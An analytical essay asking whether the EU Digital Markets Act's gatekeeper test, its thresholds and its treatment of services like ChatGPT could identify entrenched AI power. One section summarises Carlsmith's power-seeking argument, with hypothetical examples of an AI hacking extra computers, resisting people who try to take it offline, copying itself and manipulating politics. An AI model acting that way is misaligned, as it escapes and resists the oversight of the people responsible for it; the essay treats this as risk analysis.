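# Gatekeeper designation under the EU Digital Markets Act as a test for entrenched AI power

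## Designation in place of proof of abuse

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, imposes fixed duties on a small number of very large digital companies, known as gatekeepers. The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, decides which companies qualify based on their size, how many people and businesses use one of their services, and how entrenched their position is. It does not have to show that a company did anything wrong, and the test is the same whether or not the company has been fined before.

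The DMA's gatekeeper test is structural, meaning that it depends on the position an actor holds, whereas a conduct test depends on what the actor has done. EU law on the abuse of market power uses a conduct test. Much of the debate about dangerous AI similarly focuses on conduct, usually on what an AI system might try to do. The DMA is relevant to that debate because the Commission has applied a structural test to real companies for more than three years. Could a similar test identify the AI systems, or the companies behind them, whose power matters for catastrophic risk?

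### Competition law after the event

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Akman (2022), in *Regulating Competition in Digital Platform Markets*, lists the usual stages of a case: the Commission defines the relevant market, establishes that the company is dominant in it and has abused that position, and then weighs any objective justification the company offers. A case typically takes several years from opening to decision.

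Suppose a phone maker runs the only app store on its phones and ranks its own music app above a rival's. The Commission must first define the market, which could be app stores on this brand of phone, app stores on all phones, or every way of getting music onto a phone, including websites. This choice matters because a wider market usually leaves the company with a smaller share. The Commission must then show that the company is dominant, which roughly means that it can act without much regard for rivals or customers. Dominance is lawful in itself, so the Commission must also prove that the ranking was an abuse, and the company may reply that it had a good reason, such as its own app being more secure. Barring interim measures, an order to change comes only at the end of this process, and it deals with one company's practice.

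The EU's legislators made two complaints about this approach in the DMA's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law. First, enforcement starts after the conduct, and every case needs a long investigation of complicated facts. Second, existing law dealt badly or not at all with companies that have power over the businesses that depend on them but are not dominant under competition law.

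### Rules in advance

The argument for acting earlier rests on the economics of platforms. Serving one more user costs a platform almost nothing, and network effects make the service worth more to each user as others join. Users and sellers find it hard to leave, and few of them "multi-home", or use several competing services for the same purpose. Markets with these features are prone to tipping, which happens when one company gets so far ahead in scale that no other can catch up. The legislators wanted the Commission to be able to step in "before the market tips irreversibly", since there may be no rival left to protect if a decision comes years later. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) gives much the same rationale, that enforcement after the event could not by itself do enough about lasting gatekeeper power.

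The EU also wanted a single law so that companies would not face different platform rules in each member state. Some member states had begun to write their own. Germany, for example, amended its competition act in January 2021.

Under the DMA, the Commission skips most stages of an Article 102 case. It does not have to define a market or prove abuse. Nor does it have to measure how a gatekeeper's conduct affects competition, because the duties apply whatever the effect. The Commission is to disregard arguments about market definition or efficiency that a company makes to avoid designation. The gatekeeper has six months to comply for each service after the Commission lists it in a designation decision.

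A company takes on a gatekeeper's duties because of its position, but the Commission can fine it only for breaking one of them. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), it had opened seven non-compliance proceedings by April 2026. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, one had closed without a finding of breach, and four were still running.

It is unclear whether this is faster in practice. The Commission opened its first proceedings in March 2024 and announced the two fines about thirteen months later, in April 2025, whereas an abuse case can take several years. But its investigation of Alphabet, Google's parent company, opened on the same day as those of Apple and Meta and was still running two years later. The Commission maintains that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken significantly longer, if it could have achieved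 the same results at all. It is probably right about the time, but on cost it is comparing its own law with a hypothetical alternative that nobody has observed.

Akman, writing while the DMA was still a draft, thought that faster intervention is harder to get right. Akman also thought that fixed rules provide certainty but lose some of the flexibility of judging each case on its facts, in markets where practices change quickly. The Commission's explanatory memorandum, Akman noted, gave no figures for one of its founding premises, that a few large platforms capture the biggest share of the value digital services create.

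Article 102 still applies to gatekeepers alongside the DMA, and the Commission uses both. It recently opened ordinary antitrust investigations into Google's use of online content for AI and into a Meta policy that shuts other AI providers out of WhatsApp.

### Contestability and fairness

Contestability, one of the DMA's two stated aims, is the ability of other companies to overcome barriers to entry and expansion and to challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Internet search would be contestable if a company with a better search engine could realistically win users from Google, even if nobody had yet done so. According to the recitals, contestability can be weak even where several gatekeepers offer the same kind of service. Phone operating systems, where Apple and Google are both gatekeepers, seem to be the obvious example.

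Fairness is a looser idea. The legislators defined it through its opposite, an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users that gives the gatekeeper a disproportionate advantage. An example is an app store that imposes one-sided terms on developers who have nowhere else to go. The two aims overlap, since a company that nobody can challenge is free to set such terms, and the terms can make it harder to challenge. An analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024) found fairness so broad that it needs interpreting in each context, which is somewhat at odds with the law's aim of getting away from case-by-case work.

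Both aims are economic. The legislators were thinking of prices, quality, choice and innovation, and the criteria they chose for gatekeepers follow from that.

### The three criteria

In those criteria, "undertaking" is the EU law term for any entity engaged in economic activity, together with the companies linked to it by control, so Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all belong to one undertaking, Meta. A business user is a person or firm that uses a service commercially or professionally to provide goods or services to end users. An end user is anyone else who uses the service. On Booking.com, hotels are business users and travellers are end users. A firm can also count as an end user, for example when it rents cloud computing for its own purposes.

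Under Article 3(1), the Commission designates an undertaking that meets three criteria. The first is a significant impact on the EU's internal market. The recitals treat high turnover in the EU or a high market value as a strong sign of this, provided the company offers the service in at least three member states. Market value counts because it can reflect what a company may later earn from its users, even while its present turnover is low.

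The company must also provide a service that is an important gateway between business users and end users. Only the ten kinds of service that the DMA lists as "core platform services" qualify, including search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. This criterion is meant to capture dependence. If many businesses need one service to reach many customers, its provider can influence how those businesses operate, to its own advantage.

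The last requirement is an entrenched and durable position, meaning one that has lasted and that rivals can't easily dislodge. The Commission may also designate a company that does not yet hold such a position if it can foresee that the company will hold one in the near future. This provision makes the concern about tipping part of the test.

All three criteria have numerical thresholds. A company that meets them is presumed to be a gatekeeper, though it can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below them, after a market investigation. None of the criteria refers to conduct. The duties apply service by service. Microsoft, for instance, was a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn for more than three years before the Commission added its cloud business.

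### From proposal to 23 services

The Commission proposed the DMA on 15 December 2020. According to European Sources Online, an information service on EU affairs, Parliament and Council reached an informal agreement on 24 March 2022, and the act was signed on 14 September and entered into force on 1 November. The rules began to apply on 2 May 2023.

The Commission made its first designations on 5 September 2023 and announced them the next day. It named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft, with 22 services between them (Library of Congress, 2023, *European Union: Commission Designates Six 'Gatekeepers'*). Their duties began in March 2024. According to the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal*, the Commission added iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, in April 2024 and a seventh gatekeeper, Booking, in May 2024. It removed Facebook Marketplace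 from Meta's list in April 2025.

There were seven gatekeepers with 23 services when the European Commission completed its first review of the law in April 2026. The Commission left the designation criteria unchanged, according to its *DMA Review*. On 8 December 2026, it designated cloud services for the first time, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, as Kirkwood (2026) reported in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*.

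### Power-seeking, and power

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have mostly approached power from the other end, through behaviour. An influential statement of the worry is that of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The argument has six steps, all set before 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
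2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and do great damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

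Carlsmith put the chance of the whole chain at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

Power-seeking here means an AI system's active efforts to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith adds that the efforts must come from a problem with the system's objectives. He gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns, but supplies only one during certain storms. This failure is harmful, but it isn't power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to do its job better, or resisted people who tried to take it off the grid. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) similarly describes capable systems with the wrong goals as seeking power to achieve them.

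Carlsmith's examples of how an AI system might seek power in unintended ways include copying itself, manipulating politics, gaining access to money and making people more reliant on it. Any ambitious company does the last two. Carlsmith classes corporations as human agents, so a company that competes hard for profit falls outside the definition. He warns that this need not make corporations innocuous, but argues that human abilities and values limit them in ways that would not limit a corporation with no humans in it.

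Suppose an AI system runs the same company, with instructions to make it grow, and a country's hospitals end up unable to function without it. If the system won its customers by means its designers intended, it has not sought power in Carlsmith's sense. If it used means they would have forbidden, it may well have, though the hospitals are equally dependent in both cases. The word "intended" is also imprecise. Some designers might expect a system to seek power in ways they don't want and release it anyway. Carlsmith counts such cases as unintended and concedes that the choice "isn't particularly principled".

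Misaligned power-seeking can also occur without entrenched power. Carlsmith says that not all of it is especially harmful, and that a system that seeks power incompetently may never get much.

A second term, risk-relevant power, means control over resources, decisions or dependants large enough that its misuse could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. The definition does not depend on how the holder behaves. A company or an AI system can have such power, whether it seized the power, earned it in fair competition or received it as a gift.

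Gatekeeper status and risk-relevant power both depend on an actor's position, but for gatekeeper status that position is commercial. The Commission designates undertakings, which in practice means the company that provides an AI system, never the system itself. A regulator using the test for AI risk would have to believe that market position tracks risk-relevant power closely enough to keep errors tolerable, both false positives (designating actors that lack the power) and false negatives (missing actors that have it).

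## Which services can be designated, and where AI fits

Article 2(2) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists ten kinds of core platform service, and AI is not among them. A company that offers none of the ten falls outside the DMA, however large it is. AI services for the mass market first appeared shortly after the act entered into force, as the European Commission noted in its staff document of April 2026. An AI product is therefore covered only if it fits a category that legislators wrote for other services.

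### The ten categories

According to the European Commission's review report, eight of the ten categories had at least one designated service in April 2026.

| Category | Designated services, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Online intermediation (marketplaces, app stores, booking sites) | Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, Amazon Marketplace, App Store, Booking.com |
| Search engines | Google Search |
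| Social networks | TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn |
| Video sharing | YouTube |
| Messaging | WhatsApp, Messenger |
| Operating systems | Google Android, iOS, iPadOS, Windows |
| Web browsers | Chrome, Safari |
| Virtual assistants | None |
| Cloud computing | None |
| Online advertising | Google, Amazon, Meta |

The Commission first designated a gatekeeper for cloud services in December 2026. Virtual assistants now seem to be the only kind of service on the list without a gatekeeper, and they are the kind that today's AI products most resemble.

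The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that can process "demands, tasks or questions", whether the user speaks, types, shows a picture or makes a gesture, and that in response "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri are familiar examples. Any chatbot can process questions, but it is harder to show that one provides access to other services. Ordering a taxi through another company's app counts as providing access, but drafting a letter does not. Many products now do both, and the definition does not specify how much of a product's use must involve other services for it to count as a virtual assistant.

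The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses. Under that definition, a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and it returns results in any format. The DMA adds a definition of search results, which includes "a direct answer" in text or speech. A paragraph that an AI model writes after searching the web can therefore be a search result. A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training does not search any websites, so it probably falls outside the definition of a search engine.

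The DMA takes its definition of cloud computing from a 2016 cybersecurity directive. It covers services that give access to a scalable, elastic pool of shared computing resources. Renting servers to train a model clearly fits. Paying to use a finished model on someone else's servers might fit too, but the customer is then paying for the model at least as much as for the computing.

Browsers and operating systems are less promising categories for AI. A browser is an application that lets end users access and interact with web content, including a browser embedded in other software, so an AI company that releases its own browser would be in the same position as any other browser maker. An operating system controls the basic functions of hardware or software and lets applications run on it. A chatbot fits this definition poorly, even if it hosts small apps from other companies, because it usually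 runs on Windows, Android or iOS.

### Where one service ends and another begins

Some products fit more than one definition. The DMA defines a social network as a platform where end users can connect, communicate, share content and discover other people and content, including through videos and recommendations. TikTok fits this definition, but many people just watch videos on it, much as they do on YouTube. The Commission classified TikTok as a social network and YouTube as a video-sharing service. The classification affects a gatekeeper's duties. For example, gatekeepers must give business users fair terms of access to their social networks, search engines and app stores, but not to their video-sharing services.

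The Commission also has to decide how many services a company has within one category. It counts Apple's iOS and iPadOS as two operating systems but lists Safari and the App Store once each, even though people use them on both iPhones and iPads. Under the DMA's annex, services are distinct if end users or business users use them for different purposes, even within the same category. Splitting can help a company because each service then has to reach the user thresholds on its own. iPadOS fell short of them, and the Commission could designate it only after a market investigation.

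The same question would arise for ChatGPT, which people use to search the web, write, program and talk about their problems. If the Commission treated web search as a separate service, it would count only the people who use ChatGPT to search. If it treated ChatGPT as one service, it would have to choose a category for it, even though no category describes much of what people use it for.

### Three kinds of AI product

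AI inside a designated service is the simplest case. AI Overviews are short AI-generated answers shown among the results in Google Search. Because Google Search is already designated, Alphabet must ensure that the Overviews comply with the DMA, and the Commission can check them without a new decision. The Commission was already doing so when it published its staff document, partly because media companies had complained of lost traffic. Microsoft made the keyboard key that opens its Copilot assistant configurable, so users can have it open another company's AI. The Commission has also discussed with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data without consent applies when they train AI models.

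These duties do not cover everything a gatekeeper might do to rival AI companies. WhatsApp is a designated messaging service, but the Commission used antitrust law rather than the DMA when it opened a case in December 2025 over Meta's ban on rival AI assistants there. By June 2026 it had ordered Meta to let the rivals back in for free while the investigation continues (Digital Journal, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order can last up to three years, and the Commission rejected Meta's argument that the rivals did not need WhatsApp (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

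Standalone chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are not part of a designated service. Each would have to qualify in its own right, most likely as a virtual assistant or a search engine. Google's Gemini app is in much the same position, even though Google is a gatekeeper, because the duties apply service by service. In *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, Yasar, Chong and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the DMA reaches generative AI indirectly when a gatekeeper builds it into a listed service, but that the gatekeeper's duties do not apply when it offers the same technology as a separate platform.

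Models that companies sell to developers are the hardest to fit into the DMA's categories. The developer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API) and gets answers back, usually for a fee. A bank that builds its customer helpline on such a model is using it to serve its own customers, which is roughly what the DMA means by a business user. But no category clearly describes what the bank is buying, unless cloud computing is read broadly enough to include it. The bank's customers may not know whose model they are talking to, so it is also unclear whether they count as the model's end users. A thousand firms could depend on one model while its maker appears to have few users.

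A model that a company keeps for its own use isn't a service to anybody, so the DMA can't cover it. This makes sense in a law about markets, but it is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because a company might use its most capable model internally for months before selling access, or never sell access.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine, under a different law

The Commission has already classified one AI chatbot under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a companion law to the DMA that deals with illegal content and other harms to the public from online services. Under the DSA, a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can become a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine", which gives its provider extra duties.

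The DSA requires OpenAI to publish user figures for ChatGPT's search feature. The feature had 11.2 million monthly users in the EU at the end of October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported 120.4 million by October 2025, which is well over the threshold.

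The Commission still took more than ten months to act. In October 2025 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that language models might fall under the DSA but that this needed "case-by-case" analysis (The News, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*). In April 2026 OpenAI reported about 159 million users, and the Commission was still assessing the matter (Brandstätter 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). Nobody disputed the numbers, which were OpenAI's own. The delay seems to have come largely from deciding what sort of service ChatGPT was. An unnamed Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send people to a website if they ask, but that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok on X (*ChatGPT could soon be designated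 as a very large online platform*).

The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses in areas such as illegal content, harm to minors, mental health, elections and public security. It must also submit to independent audits and give data to vetted researchers. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

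It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159 million people who used search were only part of ChatGPT's EU user base, and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. The decision does not appear to separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. On that reading, the designation excludes the chat function, although OpenAI may still have to examine it because the DSA's risk assessments extend to "related systems". The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) raises the further difficulty that duties written for services that retrieve and rank web pages now apply to a system that writes its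 own answers.

None of this makes OpenAI a gatekeeper. Under the DSA, the Commission only had to establish the service's category and its number of users. Under the DMA, OpenAI would have to meet all three gatekeeper criteria, including that its service is an important gateway for businesses to reach customers. The DSA would apply to a chatbot with 159 million users in the EU even if no hotel or shop depended on it.

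Even so, the August decision makes one part of a DMA case easier. The two laws define a search engine in almost the same words, so the Commission would find it awkward to call ChatGPT's search feature a search engine under one and not the other. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", though they call it a heavier test. OpenAI may have mixed feelings about being labeled a search engine, because Google has to share search data with competing search engines, and the Commission wrote that these might include AI chatbots that offer search. A company can count as a search engine for that purpose without being a gatekeeper.

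### The April 2026 review

The DMA requires the Commission to review the act every three years and consider whether to change the list of services that can be designated. For the first review, the Commission ran a separate consultation on AI, which opened in August 2025. Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, which they thought could deal with most of the problems. A large number wanted to amend the act, some by adding a category for AI models and chatbots and others by expanding the definition of a search engine to include AI. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers and groups affiliated with them, urged caution.

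The European Commission concluded that the DMA "does not need to be revised". The Commission would apply the existing rules to AI that is part of a designated service and assess whether separate AI services warrant designation, in particular whether some of them are virtual assistants.

No company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the numerical thresholds. But a company has to notify only when a service meets all of them, so the assistants from Amazon, Apple and Google may miss one threshold while easily passing the others. Companies also decide first which category a product belongs to, and they have little reason to read the definition broadly. The Commission can still investigate a service that nobody has notified, as it did with cloud computing.

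If existing categories prove too narrow, the Commission can open an investigation under Article 19 into whether to add a new one. It has 18 months to report, and to add a category it would then have to propose an amendment for Parliament and the Council to pass. The DMA took 21 months from proposal to signature. At that pace, a new AI category would arrive more than three years after the investigation opened, and the Commission would still have to designate a gatekeeper and give it six months to comply. Treating a chatbot as a virtual assistant requires only a Commission decision, which probably explains why the Commission mentions that option first.

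The Commission has not announced a decision on any AI assistant since. On 8 December 2026, the day of the cloud designations, its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that AI and cloud were at the top of the list and that "more investigations are on the way" under both the DMA and antitrust rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*).

### The dispute over adding AI

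The case for a new category began with a forecast by Yasar and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that generative AI would concentrate in the hands of a few companies, as search and social networks had. They reasoned that the best models need computing power that few can afford, that early movers have a head start that may become entrenched, and that companies with popular products collect prompts and feedback, which improve the product and attract more users. They thought some existing duties would apply to AI with little change. For example, a gatekeeper may not use the data its business users generate to compete against them, and the same rule could protect a start-up that builds its product on a larger company's model.

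Their example of unfair conduct is a less convincing argument for a new category. Microsoft had reportedly threatened to cut off customers who were using data from its search index to build their own AI tools. But a search index is part of a search engine, and search engines are already on the DMA's list of core platform services.

The gatekeepers reply that competition in AI is strong. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, made the same point in its response to the review, adding that start-ups, not the established platforms, took the early lead. Changes in which companies are named as prominent give this some support. In 2023 Yasar and colleagues named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the leading companies. ICLE, responding to a consultation that opened about two years later, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as its examples of the services a generative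 AI category would capture. Anthropic had joined the group, and Microsoft and Meta were missing from the examples. Early movers do not seem to have secured the market, though the list is still short. Many respondents also told the European Commission that independent AI companies depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing, so power may be more durable there than among chatbots.

ICLE's main objection is that AI is not one service. Language models, tools that read medical scans and models that predict the shapes of proteins do not compete with one another. ICLE expects that regulators would misjudge who has market power if a single "AI" category lumped them together. This seems right, but few people want such a category. The proposals in the consultation were narrower, covering AI models and chatbots. The Commission also warned against using "AI" loosely, since the term can mean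 a model, a chatbot or a feature of a search engine.

ICLE also opposes a narrower category for chatbots because the technology is too young. It argues that nobody yet knows what the main kinds of AI service will be, and that fixed rules might discourage companies from trying new designs. The obvious reply is that the market may tip toward a dominant firm while regulators wait for the technology to settle. But ICLE's objection is stronger against a list of service categories than against regulation in general. A category drafted in 2023 around text chatbots might already be a poor fit for software that shops and books travel for a user.

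ICLE would prefer case-by-case enforcement of competition law, which EU legislators found too slow when they wrote the DMA. The WhatsApp case gives ICLE some support, since the Commission obtained an order within about six months without any new category. However, the order is only temporary, and the Commission could intervene only after Meta had shut its rivals out.

The Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly power, thinks the Commission should not wait for an amendment. In its reaction to the review, it called on the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants as virtual assistants immediately and to formally investigate new categories such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. It complained that the Commission had named AI as a priority without committing to anything concrete. The Commission's answer, in effect,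 is that the market is changing quickly and that it is watching, which does little to address the complaint. But immediate designation is also a problem, because an assistant that fits the definition must still be an important gateway for businesses, and for most chatbots nobody has yet shown this.

The European Parliament's position is closer to the enforcement camp than its strong language suggests. Its resolution *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), passed two days after the review, warns that access to computing power, advanced models and data may create new forms of dependence. It also notes that several provisions already help AI developers compete with gatekeepers. Parliament's most specific fear is that AI in Google's search will let the company control a purchase from the first query to the decision to buy, reducing independent merchants to fulfilling Google's orders.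 That is a serious worry, but Google Search is already a designated service, so the Commission could act on it without changing the list.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a chatbot acts as an intermediary between businesses and their customers. It does when it recommends a hotel and takes the booking, but not when it explains a tax form or corrects an essay. ChatGPT is moving toward the intermediary role. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that, a few weeks before the DSA designation, OpenAI announced it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe. Online advertising is one of the ten categories, but it counts only if the same company also provides a service in one of the other nine. OpenAI's advertising business could therefore become a core platform service only if ChatGPT, or another OpenAI product, already is one.

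## The numerical thresholds, applied to ChatGPT and Anthropic

Once the Commission has decided which category a product belongs to, most of the designation test is numerical. Article 3(2) of the DMA sets thresholds for money, users and time, and the law presumes that a company meeting all of them is a gatekeeper. According to public figures, ChatGPT's search function has about four times as many users as the law requires, but it has not had them for long enough. Anthropic is worth roughly twenty times the required amount but, by its own account, has far fewer users than required.

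### The presumption as a formula

For one company and one of its services, at the end of financial year t:

> G = (T ∨ V) ∧ S ∧ U(t) ∧ U(t−1) ∧ U(t−2)

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". G is true if the law presumes that the company is a gatekeeper for that service. The other letters are conditions that are either true or false:

- T: the company's turnover in the EU was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years.
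- V: the company's average market value was at least €75 billion in the last financial year.
- S: the company provides the same core platform service in at least three member states.
- U(y): in year y, the service averaged 45 million or more active end users a month in the EU, and had 10,000 or more active business users there over the year.

The money conditions, together with S, stand in for a significant impact on the internal market, U(t) for an important gateway, and the run of three years for an entrenched and durable position. Although the run includes the latest year, U(t) matters as a separate test when a service has passed it for only a year or two. The law then already presumes that the service is an important gateway, and the argument is about whether its position is entrenched.

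T covers only sales in the EU, while V covers the value of the whole company worldwide. A company with modest European sales can therefore meet the financial threshold through V alone. According to the recitals, one reason for counting market value is that rich companies can easily raise money and use it to buy others. If a company's shares are not publicly traded, V uses an "equivalent fair market value" instead of the market price.

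T and V apply to the whole undertaking, while S and U apply to a single service. A conglomerate's full wealth therefore counts for every service it offers, however small. An existing gatekeeper doesn't face the financial test again when it launches a new service, but it has to notify the Commission once that service has met the user thresholds for three years. For Google's Gemini app, then, only the user thresholds are in question.

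Frontier Economics' *Closed Gates* (2022) criticised this combination, using Microsoft's search engine Bing as an example. Bing had a reported 3.7% of the European search market, but Microsoft is very large, and many people use Bing at least once a month because it is the default on their computer. The consultancy worried that weak services would end up with the same duties as dominant ones, which could make it harder for them to compete. It was right that Bing would pass the user threshold. Microsoft now declares 119 million monthly EU users for Bing under the DSA, well above the DMA's figure, but the Commission has not designated it.

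### Where the numbers came from

The European Commission chose the thresholds partly by looking at how many companies they would cover. In its 2020 impact assessment, it picked measurable stand-ins for size, dependency and persistence, and estimated the effect of several cut-offs. Turnover here means turnover in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

| Cut-off | Companies caught |
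|---|---|
| Turnover of €1 billion, one service with many dependent users | More than 25 |
| Turnover of €6.5–7.5 billion, one service with 30–45 million end users and 10,000 business users | 10 to 15 |
| Turnover of €5–6 billion, two services, at least one of them with those user numbers | 5 to 7 |

The Commission rejected the €1 billion version because it would produce many false positives. It called the choice between higher and lower figures "a legitimate political choice", which seems fair because there is no specific number of users at which businesses become dependent on a platform. The final law uses the figures at the top of the ranges in the middle row. There were only seven gatekeepers in April 2026, partly because a company that meets the thresholds can still rebut the presumption.

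The Commission originally proposed thresholds of €6.5 billion in turnover or €65 billion in market value, and Parliament wanted €8 billion or €80 billion. The German Startup Association (2022) supported Parliament's figures because it feared that the law would otherwise cover European digital companies "unnecessarily early". The legislators settled on €7.5 billion or €75 billion. Frontier Economics expected the change to matter only for companies near the thresholds, such as Booking.com and Airbnb, since the largest platforms were far above all of these figures. The Commission designated Booking as a gatekeeper in 2024 but has not designated Airbnb.

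The threshold of 45 million end users is about 10% of the EU's population. The legislators wanted the thresholds to represent a substantial share of the population and a substantial share of the businesses that use these platforms. The threshold of 10,000 business users is harder to reconcile with that aim, because it is a tiny fraction of the European businesses that have a website or sell online. In practice, most consumer services that miss the thresholds probably have too few end users.

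The Commission considered more direct measures of contestability, such as how many customers use several competing services and how often innovative newcomers enter the market, but dropped them because it wanted objective figures. It also decided against the market-power test used in telecoms regulation, which it thought was poorly suited to the variety of platform businesses. So the thresholds measure things that a company can look up in its own records and that usually go along with being hard to dislodge, not whether anyone could dislodge it.

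The Commission can update the counting methods without a new law, but it can't change the amounts. A company's value can rise with the stock market while the €75 billion threshold stays fixed, so V probably becomes easier to meet over time.

### How to count a user

An annex to the DMA sets out the rules for counting users. Each person who uses a service in a given month counts as one unique user for that month, whether they asked it one question or worked with it all day. The monthly counts are then averaged over "the largest part of the financial year". The company may leave out unusual months, such as one with an unforeseen spike, but not months affected by a regular event like an annual sale.

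Companies start by counting logged-in users, since this carries the least risk of counting someone twice. If people can also use the service without logging in, the company must add figures based on other identifiers, such as IP addresses or cookies. These figures are less reliable because one person with a phone and a laptop can be counted twice, while a family sharing a connection can be counted as one person. The annex therefore lets companies use the best available approximation, but it gives them no legal basis for tracking people to improve the count.

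Business users count by the year. Each business account is one business user, and where a service has no business accounts, each undertaking is one. What makes a business "active" depends on the category, and the differences are large. These are the two categories most relevant to ChatGPT:

| Category | An active end user | An active business user |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Made a query or otherwise used the service during the month | Has a business website in the search engine's index during the year |
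| Virtual assistant | Activated the assistant, asked a question, reached a service by command or controlled a device during the month | Is a developer who offered an app for the assistant, or a way to reach an existing app through it, during the year |

A bakery with a website can be a business user of a search engine its owner has never heard of, whereas a business user of a virtual assistant has to build something for it.

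Bruegel's *The difficulty of designating gatekeepers under the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) found several gaps in these rules. It proposed excluding people who are inactive for most of the year, such as those who shop on Amazon in only one month, because they would inflate the average number of users. This problem seems minor, since someone who appears in one month out of twelve adds only a twelfth of a user to the yearly average. The paper also proposed using the median market value over the year instead of the average. That change would matter more for AI companies, whose values can jump within a few months, because a yearly median ignores a jump in the last quarter.

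Companies measure themselves against the thresholds, and a company that meets all of them must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company. If a company fails to notify and doesn't answer a request for information, the Commission can still designate it based on the information available. The Commission must also check at least once a year whether new companies qualify.

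### ChatGPT's search function

OpenAI probably meets the financial threshold. Investors have valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars, far above €75 billion, and it offers ChatGPT across the EU. The remaining tests are how many users ChatGPT has and how long it has had them.

OpenAI published the half-yearly figures below under the DSA. The latest is from its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, and the others are from reports by The Decoder, Agence Europe and Brandstätter. OpenAI announced the fourth figure in April 2026, so it presumably covers the six months to March.

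| Six months to | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The DMA works in financial years, so these half-years have to be fitted to them. Assume that OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year.

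1. In 2024, the service fell short. It averaged 11.2 million users in the six months to October, and even the following half-year stayed below 45 million.
2. In 2025, it passed. It averaged 120.4 million from April to September. If nobody at all had used it in the other six months, the average for the whole year would still have been 60.2 million.
3. In 2026, it has passed as well. The same calculation, using 185.6 million for April to September, gives at least 92.8 million for the year.
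4. The earliest possible third year is 2027.

On these figures, ChatGPT search would complete the required three financial years on 31 December 2027. OpenAI would have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028. The Commission would then have 45 working days, until about May, to decide on designation, and the duties would apply from about November 2028. By then the feature would have been above the threshold for about three and a half years.

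This calculation applies the DMA's thresholds to user figures reported under the DSA. Apple's *European DSA Recipients of Services Report* explains that the DSA counts business users, consumers and anyone else using the service together as "recipients". The DMA counts end users and business users separately and averages over a different period. OpenAI says its figure should not be used for other purposes. According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, the Commission publishes the companies' DSA figures without endorsing how they calculated them.

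The difference hardly matters for the end-user threshold at this size. About three-quarters of the 185.6 million would have to drop out of the count before ChatGPT search fell below 45 million, and a change of method seems unlikely to remove that many. The difference would have mattered a good deal in early 2025, when the DSA figure was 41.3 million.

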